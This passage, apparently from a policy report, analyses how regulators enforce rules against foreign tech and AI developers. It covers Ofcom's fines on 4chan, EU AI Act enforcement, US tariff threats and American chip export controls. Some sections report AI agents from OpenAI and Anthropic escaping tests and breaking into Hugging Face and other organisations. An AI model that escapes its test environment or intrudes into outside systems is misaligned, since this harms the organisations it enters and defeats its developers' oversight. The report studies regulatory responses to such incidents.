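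DeepSeek has complied with regulators when they asked for little and the market was worth keeping. It suspended downloads in South Korea in February 2025 and restored them in April after changing its privacy practices. In Italy, the competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot makes things up, and closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings. DeepSeek had rejected the Garante's authority a year earlier, but adding a warning is much easier than changing where and how a company handles its users' data.

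### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan is an American forum where people post anonymously. Ofcom has tried to make it obey the Online Safety Act, a British law that requires websites with users in Britain to assess the risk of illegal content and to keep children away from pornography. The forum had told advertisers that it had over 20 million monthly visitors, more than 7% of them British, according to the court ruling quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

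In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its risk assessment and got no answer. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records a fine of £20,000 in October 2025, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, and another £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for the lack of age checks, plus up to £800 a day from early April to 1 June. If every daily penalty ran in full, 4chan would owe £594,000. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered the March fines with a cartoon of a giant hamster, as City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine* reports, and 4chan has paid nothing.

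In August 2025 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, also sued in federal court in Washington to stop Ofcom from applying the UK's Online Safety Act to them. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026, because American law protects foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits and Ofcom was acting as a regulator, not a business. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, stresses that the judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in America.

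The judge did strongly hint that Ofcom would struggle to collect. He wrote that the forums had nothing abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to seek its money in an American court, where the forums could defend themselves. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes him as saying that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the constitution, and need not enforce penal judgments even when they are constitutional. The remarks are not binding, and Byrne is a partisan source. But they closely follow older cases, and a regulator's lawyers would advise it to expect to lose.

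Ofcom has struggled to collect fines from other providers besides 4chan. Griffiths (2026), the official in charge of online safety at Ofcom, told a House of Lords committee in a letter of 6 October that the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7m. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, about 2% of the amount fined. Ofcom's chairman told MPs that it had added about 450 people since taking on online safety, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). This large sunk cost plainly shows that Ofcom is serious, but 4chan already expected to be fined and doubted that Ofcom could collect the money. We can probably infer little about large companies from the payment rate, since Griffiths explains that the early cases mostly concerned small services based overseas.

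The fined companies changed their behaviour much more often than they paid. In LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, says that of the nine that had not paid, two had introduced effective age checks, four had blocked visitors from Britain, and three were still available with the risks unaddressed. This may be because Ofcom has a stronger threat than the fine. If a site keeps breaking the rules, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to drop it and internet providers to block it in Britain, and those firms do have British assets. Ofcom cannot ask for such an order over an unpaid fine alone, so a site that complies or leaves Britain is safe from one even if it never pays.

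Griffiths suggested that Parliament change the law so that a site could be blocked for not paying its fines. That would give a site that earns money in Britain some reason to pay. It would also make complying more expensive, since the site would have to pay its old fines as well as install age checks, and some sites would probably leave instead. 4chan may not care about a block. Byrne says his client has already "priced that in", and that a block would amount to Britain censoring its own people.

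### American shield laws

A host state can go beyond declining to help and forbid its courts to enforce certain foreign judgments. Congress did this in 2010, after British courts had become a common place to sue American authors. The SPEECH Act bars American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. It covers only defamation, so it does not apply to Ofcom's fines or to the fines on Clearview.

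Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would each remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them over censorship orders, according to Byrne, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Judge Contreras based his ruling on that immunity and noted that Congress could change it. Neither bill was law in October 2026.

Such a law would make retaliation more likely, because retaliation would no longer depend on the White House. A president may drop a dispute with London to get a trade deal, but a company that sued the regulator would have no reason to drop its case. The regulator could ignore an American judgment, as 4chan ignores Ofcom's fines, unless the law let the company seize British government property in the United States. It is also unclear whether an order to pause training an AI model would count as censorship, though developers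 would surely argue that it does, since a model's output is mostly text.

### What withdrawal achieves

How much a regulator gains when a company leaves depends on where the harm happens. Ofcom wants to protect people in Britain, and a site that blocks British visitors does this for everyone except those who disguise their location. A suicide forum based abroad blocked people in Britain but remained open to everyone else, and in July 2026 Ofcom said that the block was as much as the Act could achieve.

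Clearview's withdrawal achieved less, because the company stopped offering its service to British organisations but a police officer in another country can still search for a British person's face. In October 2023 Clearview said its database held more than 30 billion images, and by October 2025 it claimed twice as many.

A regulator that demanded a developer stop building a dangerous AI system would gain even less if the developer withdrew from its market instead. If the regulator fears that the system could escape the developer's control or help someone make a weapon, its country is still exposed after the withdrawal. The developer loses some customers and keeps training the system. A fine could change that decision only if the developer would lose more by leaving the regulator's territory than by stopping.

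## The EU AI Act and American developers

American AI developers have much more to lose in Europe than Clearview did. They have offices, staff and paying customers in the European Union, and the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine them or take their models off the market. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and by early December it had used only the mildest, the power to request information. Meanwhile, the American government was threatening tariffs over fines under other European technology laws. A developer judging whether the Commission will carry out its threats therefore also has to consider how seriously the Commission takes the threat of tariffs.

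### What the Commission can do

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. As Stan notes, the rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there. Every developer must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

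Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these harms. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

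According to Mondaq, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, can act in steps. It starts by requesting documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model. The Commission can then order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can fine a developer for breaking the rules, but also for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation, so a developer that stalls at the first step already risks a fine.

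Before ordering changes, the Commission may discuss with the developer what commitments it could make. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. This gives the developer some of the assurance that the Italian order against DeepSeek lacked.

None of these steps expressly lets the Commission stop a training run in California. The Commission could order a developer to reduce a risk that arises during development, and the developer might be able to comply only by pausing training. The courts would probably have to decide whether the Act authorizes an order with that effect.

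### The fine and the market

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so the €15m figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500m. OpenAI's finance chief said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20bn in 2025. If that were its annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600m. Annualised revenue projects a recent month's sales over a whole year, so it overstates the 2025 turnover of a growing company like OpenAI. OpenAI's sales have grown since then, which raises the maximum fine.

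If the EU brings in a fifth of OpenAI's sales, and half of that money is left after the cost of running the models, losing the market would cost OpenAI $2bn a year, more than three times the maximum fine. Both assumptions are guesses, but with the same margin, a year's exclusion would cost more than the maximum fine as long as the EU accounts for more than 6% of sales.

Google could lose more from a fine than from an order to withdraw its Gemini models. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350bn in 2024, so the maximum fine would be about $10.5bn. Alphabet earned $102bn of that revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but mostly from advertising, and much of this income would continue if the Commission ordered Google to withdraw Gemini. A company that sells little besides AI has more to fear from exclusion than from a fine.

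The Commission may also fine companies far less than the law allows. Under the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest online platforms, it can fine a company up to 10% of turnover. In July 2026 it fined Google €890m under that law, about 0.3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. The same share of OpenAI's revenue would be around $60m, which a company of that size could treat as an ordinary expense.

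Companies that want to sell in Europe often follow European rules everywhere, because making one product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". It may well happen with AI, since a developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If the developer tests that model more thoroughly to satisfy the European Commission, Americans get the better-tested model too.

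Many developers have accepted the Commission's terms so far. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they comply with the Act. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

Developers can easily make a model unavailable in one region. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its next models that process both images and text in the EU because it could not predict how regulators would treat them. The Brussels effect is therefore strongest for demands that cost developers less to meet than the European market is worth to them. A pause that puts a developer's lead over its rivals at risk could easily cost it more than that market is worth.

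### From questions to a possible investigation

The Commission had a serious case to consider as soon as it could enforce the Act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

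The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August, though sources disagree on the day. Mätzler, who represents AI developers before the Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, at least for some of the requests, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which was online by 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers "this week". She posted about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the later date.

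On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Mondaq says that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data because they had not published the required summaries. The other requests concerned safety and security.

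The questions that OpenAI and Anthropic had received about the hacks became public in October. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. An information request is only a preliminary step, though some outlets called this one an investigation.

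Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Its unnamed sources expected the proceedings to open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies to its requests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says those replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg also relied on unnamed sources for its account of what the Commission asked, including whether the hacks had affected organisations in the EU.

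If the Commission opens a case, it will have to address the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek points out that the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks arising from development. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says instead that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

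Many people doubt this reading. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover testing. Legal experts cited in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also question how far the Commission's powers reach.

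The exemption may not fully protect OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two models that hacked Hugging Face was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it can hardly argue that the model had not yet reached the market. The other model might still be exempt.

### American threats over European fines

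The American government began pushing back before the Commission could enforce the AI Act. In September 2025, the Commission fined Google €2.95bn over its advertising business. President Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows the US Trade Representative to investigate unfair foreign practices and impose tariffs in response, but no investigation of the fine followed.

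In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120m, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of promoting censorship. They were Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed Europe's rules on online content, and four campaigners against hate speech and disinformation. The United States loses almost nothing by imposing visa bans, so the threat of more is easy to believe, but none of the five had the power to cancel a fine.

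Trump next threatened a 100% tariff on European countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. His most direct threat came on 24 July 2026, after the €890m fine on Google. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) explains that the total combined two fines, one for favouring Google's own services in search results and one for restricting how app developers direct customers to buy elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026) reports that Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and wrote that the penalties "will be entirely reversed". He also promised a substantial tariff as soon as possible.

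Trump seems not to have followed through on his threat of a Section 301 investigation. Such an investigation formally begins when the Trade Representative publishes a notice and asks the other government for consultations, and no report of either had emerged by the end of November. Supporters were also still pressing for an investigation, which suggests that none had begun. RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026) reports that a Washington group launched an advertising campaign on 12 October to persuade Trump to act on his threat. On 28 November, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) called for "formally initiating" the investigation.

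| Date | American threat or action | What prompted it | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Section 301 investigation | €2.95bn fine on Google | None opened |
| December 2025 | Visa bans | European rules on online content | Five people barred |
| June 2026 | 100% tariff | Planned digital taxes | No sign of the tariff |
| July 2026 | Section 301 investigation and tariff | €890m fine on Google | No sign of a formal investigation |
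| September 2026 | Support for X in court | €120m fine on X | Application filed |

The easier measures went ahead, and there is no sign of the harder ones. But the US government has shown that it can use Section 301 against Europe. In March 2026, it began an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in the EU and 15 other economies. On 25 November, it proposed tariffs of up to 15% on European goods, or 20% if it finds Europe's existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. Hearings start in late January 2027.

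That process took more than eight months to produce a proposal. Trump has had less room to impose sudden tariffs since the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February 2026, so the Commission would probably see a tariff over digital fines coming and have time to bargain. But without opening a new case, the Trade Representative could try to use the 20% rate to punish Europe for fining technology companies. He had already said that the fine on Google "creates uncertainty" for the EU-US trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

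Europe also has little assurance that giving way on the fine would spare it new American tariffs. Shortly before Trump's post in July, the United States imposed duties of at least 10% on goods from about 60 trading partners, including the EU, citing forced labour.

In September the Justice Department asked an EU court to let it support X's challenge to its fine. It argued that the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The argument is weak in X's case, because X has an office in Dublin and millions of European users. But the court would annul the fine if it accepted the argument, whereas the threat of tariffs had not got Google's fines cancelled.

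### Who would pay

Fining a foreign company usually costs a jurisdiction's own public almost nothing, but American retaliation could make it very expensive. The EU exported goods worth about €530bn to the United States in 2024. If the American tariff rose from 15% to 20% on all of these goods and trade stayed the same, the extra duties would come to about €26bn a year. The real sum would be lower because some products would be exempt and sales would fall.

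The maximum AI Act fine on OpenAI, based on its 2025 revenue, is about €0.5bn. A year of the threatened tariffs would cost about fifty times as much, so even a 2% chance of triggering them has an expected cost about equal to the fine. The Commission hopes a fine would also make developers behave more safely, but a tariff threat that is unlikely to be carried out can still make it hesitate.

American importers would pay the duties first, then pass some of the cost on to their customers and press their European suppliers for lower prices. European carmakers and machine builders could complain to their governments before the Commission decides anything. As with sanctions, the people a penalty would protect are unlikely to speak up as loudly.

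Restricting a model would also hurt its European users, especially businesses that have built products on it. An unnamed EU official told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because it depends on American technology. The official suggested that Europe build its own. Benifei wants public money for chips, data centres and a research laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva. These investments could make the threat of exclusion more credible by giving customers an alternative, but building one would take years.

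The American government can also withhold models from Europe. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because Washington had restricted the model's distribution abroad. The Commission's threat to close the European market has little force when the American government will not let the developer sell the model there.

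American companies have mixed interests in the dispute. Google would gain if tariffs forced the Commission to cancel its fines. But a 2023 EU law allows the bloc to respond to economic coercion by restricting foreign services and investment as well as goods. American technology firms earn a great deal in Europe and would be obvious targets, so they may prefer that the White House threaten tariffs rather than impose them.

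European companies that sell to the American government are at risk too. The group behind the October campaign wants federal agencies to review their contracts with European firms. Cancelling contracts would also burden the American government, because its agencies would have to find other suppliers.

### Whether the pressure has worked

The Commission denies that American pressure affects its decisions. When the Justice Department backed X, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and that it was enforcing them objectively. The Commission also says that its laws do not target any nationality, according to Lee in *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge against EU’s fine*. European regulators have also fined Chinese-owned firms. RedState, which thinks Europe treats American companies unfairly, notes that TikTok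 was fined €345m and €530m over its handling of personal data.

The Commission has also kept opening cases. It began antitrust investigations into Meta and Google over their AI services in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight*. In January 2026, weeks after the visa bans, it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its AI tool, Grok. It fined Google in July, despite Trump's threat over the previous fine.

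There is better evidence that pressure affects the timing of decisions. In September 2025 the Commission delayed its €2.95bn fine on Google for several days, reportedly because its trade commissioner feared the fine would endanger a tariff deal with Washington. The official who spoke to AFP suggested that such caution might extend to the AI Act. Pressure may also have made the fines smaller. The €890m fine was far below the legal maximum, but so are most fines, and nobody outside the Commission knows how large it would have been without the threats.

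The Commission may be especially open to this pressure because it both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade deals. Ireland's data-protection regulator, which does not negotiate trade, fined Meta €1.2bn in 2023. Benifei wants the AI Office to have "operational independence". This would make it harder for the Commission's trade officials to hold back a penalty, so a developer would have less to gain by asking Washington for help.

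Some people see the delay of another part of the AI Act as a concession to the United States. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to face new duties in August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that other safety laws regulate.

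The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets broad requirements, and companies were supposed to use standards to work out how to meet them. The European standards bodies had already missed their deadline when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Under the Commission's original proposal, the new duties would have started once standards or other guidance were ready, or by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest.

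In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the Act. American officials and technology companies were also pressing for changes to it, and the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Brussels had been discussing changes with the Trump administration.

The missing standards and European lobbying explain the delay to the high-risk rules better than American pressure does. Many of the companies with high-risk systems are European, whereas the rules for general-purpose models fall most heavily on American developers. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have had more reason to delay the general-purpose rules. The European companies had asked for a pause to those rules too, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 as planned. American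 pressure may still have made the delay easier to pass.

### Staff and unused penalties

The AI Office is small for the work it has to do. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. AFP later reported a total of about 125. The Commission has proposed adding 38 people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. By comparison, Ofcom added about 450 people after taking on online safety in Britain alone.

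With so few people, the Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own incidents, but a developer that concealed one might expect the Office to miss it. More technical staff would make detection more likely, and would make it more credible that the Office could evaluate a model and defend its findings in court. The Office can manage with fewer people if it concentrates on the few companies that build the most powerful models, as Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI recommends.

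Researchers and campaign groups, including SaferAI, wrote to the Commission before its powers took effect. According to Soares, they argued that nobody would take the rules seriously unless the Commission penalised companies that deserved it. Touzet said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

The Commission had fined no one under these rules by early December, but four months is too short to conclude that it never will. Its investigation of X took two years to produce a fine. Opening proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would show that it is prepared to risk an American reaction, though it could still close them without a penalty.

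Losing an early case could also damage the Commission's reputation. If the courts ruled that the Act does not cover models that escape from tests, every developer would know that the Commission could not punish it for such an accident. A fine for withholding information would be easier to defend, because it would not depend on whether the Act covers testing. It would show that the Commission is willing to penalise an American company, but the company could end the dispute by handing over the documents, without changing how it tests its models.

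## American export controls and Chinese developers

The United States can hurt AI developers that have no American customers, because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American technology. The European Commission can threaten only companies that want to do business in Europe. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best chips from Chinese companies. Penalties against particular Chinese companies have been harder to carry out, because China can withhold goods that Americans need.

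### How the controls reach abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods exporters may send abroad without a licence. Its chip controls began on 7 October 2022 and covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and some of the machinery for making them (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). For most Chinese buyers, the Bureau applies a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses a licence unless the exporter shows a special reason to grant one.

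A Chinese company cannot avoid the American licence requirement for advanced chips by ordering through a foreign office. The requirement covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). This had become unclear after the Trump administration dropped a broader Biden-era rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed it in guidance on 31 May. The guidance also let legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

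The Entity List names organisations that need a licence even for many goods that other buyers can get without one. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A listed company that changes its behaviour therefore has to satisfy every department to be removed.

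American export law would not normally cover a chip that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China. The foreign direct product rule extends the law to foreign goods made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant that relies on American equipment. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using American machines and software. When Washington applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying it.

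The United States directs most of its export control threats at suppliers, which it can punish. American officials have no power to search a factory in Taiwan, but TSMC needs American machines, spare parts and customers, so it has far more to lose by disobeying than it could earn from any Chinese buyer.

### Suppliers in four other countries

Export controls can deny Chinese developers advanced chips because few companies can do the hardest work in making them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Japanese companies supply other essential machines and many of the chemicals. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. A Chinese chipmaker would need substitutes for all of these products to match TSMC.

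Washington therefore needs the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments to cooperate with its export controls, or at least not to obstruct them. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, and both the Netherlands and Japan restricted some less advanced equipment in 2023. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. It exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not from South Korea or Taiwan.

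Governments of countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment have reasons to resist American export controls. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, for example. The United States could punish a company that ignored its rules by withholding American parts, but a ban that stopped production at ASML or TSMC would also leave Nvidia without chips. American threats against these suppliers are most credible when they concern sales to only a few Chinese customers, because the suppliers can then obey without losing most of their business.

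### Denial without a demand

Denying chips to a developer slows its work whether or not it complies or believes any threat. A threat meant to change the developer's conduct can work only if the developer knows what it must do and expects the penalty to stop once it complies.

The United States used such a threat successfully against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, in 2018. The Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE because the company had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips, so it halted its main operations within weeks. It then agreed to pay $1bn, put another $400m in escrow, replace its board and accept American monitors, and the department lifted the ban in July. President Trump had intervened at Xi Jinping's request, which may have won ZTE easier terms.

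Washington has not publicly offered Chinese AI developers a similar bargain. If DeepSeek stopped training new models tomorrow, it would still face the same chip controls. The chance of suffering the penalty despite complying (a in the earlier formula) is close to 1, so the threat gives the developer no reason to comply. The controls may still achieve their purpose of limiting Chinese companies' computing power.

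A government that has already withheld its best chips also has less left to threaten developers with. It could still offer to supply chips in return for a pause or an inspection, but the developer would have to trust it to keep supplying them. There is some evidence that the Bureau rewards compliance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions lifted for Chinese entities* describes how the Bureau removed a Chinese organisation and several aliases of another from the Entity List in November 2025, partly because they had promised stricter compliance with export rules. Those promises concerned how the organisations handled American goods, which is much easier to change than a developer's whole research programme.

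### Reversals on the H20 and H200

American policy on particular chips has changed often enough to make any long-term promise doubtful.

| Date | American decision | Consequence for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most advanced chips | Lost the A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits | Lost the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit the first limits |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, designed to fit the second limits | Sales stopped |
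| July and August 2025 | Licences for the H20 promised, then tied to a 15% share of revenue for the government | Could buy the H20 again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Could apply for a much faster chip |

The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders and that sales to China will not exceed half the number shipped to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use, but none of the conditions limits what it may train.

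The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A Chinese developer might therefore get H200s for a site in Shanghai but not for one in Malaysia. This makes some sense if Washington wants to control each shipment directly, since the rule applies the easier review only to chips exported from the United States.

After Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators made the offer less valuable by discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50m worth in the quarter to October 2025. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told not to let the H200 in. Drezner's argument that states resist concessions when they expect more disputes helps explain why Beijing would turn down a chip that many Chinese developers wanted. Such a state may not want its companies to depend on a supplier that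 could cut them off again.

### Rare earths as retaliation

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over minerals that other countries need in small amounts. It refines most of the world's rare earths and makes about nine-tenths of the magnets made from them, which are used in cars, wind turbines and weapons. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls.

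In April 2025, China responded to the large tariffs Trump had announced by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. American carmakers and other manufacturers soon ran short of magnets. Both governments learned from this first round how much damage such a measure could do.

The second round was a response to export controls. The Bureau's Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company they own at least half of. Until then, a listed company's subsidiaries could usually keep buying unless they were also on the list. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another would also face restrictions.

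On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would need Beijing's permission to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The requirement closely resembled the American product rule, since it would have let China control trade between other countries.

The two governments suspended both measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* says China also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

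The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to extend their truce, but only until 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China announced a matching extension on 9 November. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that the suspension of China's separate curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony runs until 27 January.

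Because the controls are only suspended, either government can restore its own quickly. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that the Affiliates Rule has not been repealed and that the Bureau can reinstate it without further notice. Each deadline gives both governments another chance to threaten each other, but also a reason not to provoke a dispute just beforehand.

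### The withheld listing of DeepSeek

In June 2026 it emerged that the truce had protected particular companies. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, relays a Reuters report that the interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but that the Trump administration then held off because it feared worsening relations with Beijing. The committee's approval normally leads to a listing, so the political decision not to proceed was unusual.

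American officials already believed they had a strong case against DeepSeek. According to Stan, a senior State Department official had said in 2025 that the company supported China's military and intelligence operations. A company in DeepSeek's position could conclude that American officials might find it guilty and still do nothing. In the earlier model, the chance of detection (p) was high, but the chance of action after detection (q) was low.

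The listing might also have done less damage to DeepSeek than its name suggests, because the general controls already kept the best chips from the company. A listing would have extended the licence requirement to more ordinary American goods and, after January 2026, would probably have closed the new route to H200s. Washington therefore had little to gain from listing DeepSeek and a great deal to lose if China cut off rare earths again. Other companies can learn more from its restraint about the harm Chinese retaliation could do than about whether Washington wants to limit Chinese AI.

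CXMT makes memory chips with foreign equipment, so a listing could slow its factories. The delay gave it time to order machines and spare parts before the rules changed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions imposed on 36 entities* records that the Bureau listed Yangtze Memory, a Chinese competitor of CXMT, in December 2022. CXMT therefore had reason to take the threat seriously, even if it did not expect to be listed immediately.

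The other companies learned that they might be on a list they had not seen. They could carry on as before if they were confident that the truce would last, but otherwise they had good reason to stockpile American goods. The report did not explain how to avoid a listing, so it gave them little reason to change the conduct that worried American officials.

Beijing learned that its threats could hold back a decision American officials had already made. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese professor who called the reported restraint a positive signal for relations and thought it would help dialogue continue. Neither he nor the Foreign Ministry offered any concession on DeepSeek in return.

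Washington has not publicly named a condition that would trigger DeepSeek's listing or permanently rule it out. Without such a condition, holding the listing in reserve does not amount to a threat, even one for later use. Whether DeepSeek was listed depended mostly on relations between the American and Chinese governments, which the company could do little to influence.

The United States went ahead with some less disruptive measures. Global Times notes that less than two weeks before the Reuters report, the United States had added Alibaba, Baidu and two Chinese carmakers to a separate list of companies with alleged military links, which mainly restricts business with the Defense Department. The October order against DeepSeek's products in federal agencies also prevented little or no trade in American chips.

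There is no sign that DeepSeek or CXMT had been added to the Entity List by the end of November 2026. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, the Commerce Department had made no additions to the list since October 2025 until it added seven companies in Southeast Asia late that November. One belonged to Alibaba, so the department was again willing to penalise part of a large Chinese technology group, although it chose a unit outside China.

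### Rented chips and the November rule

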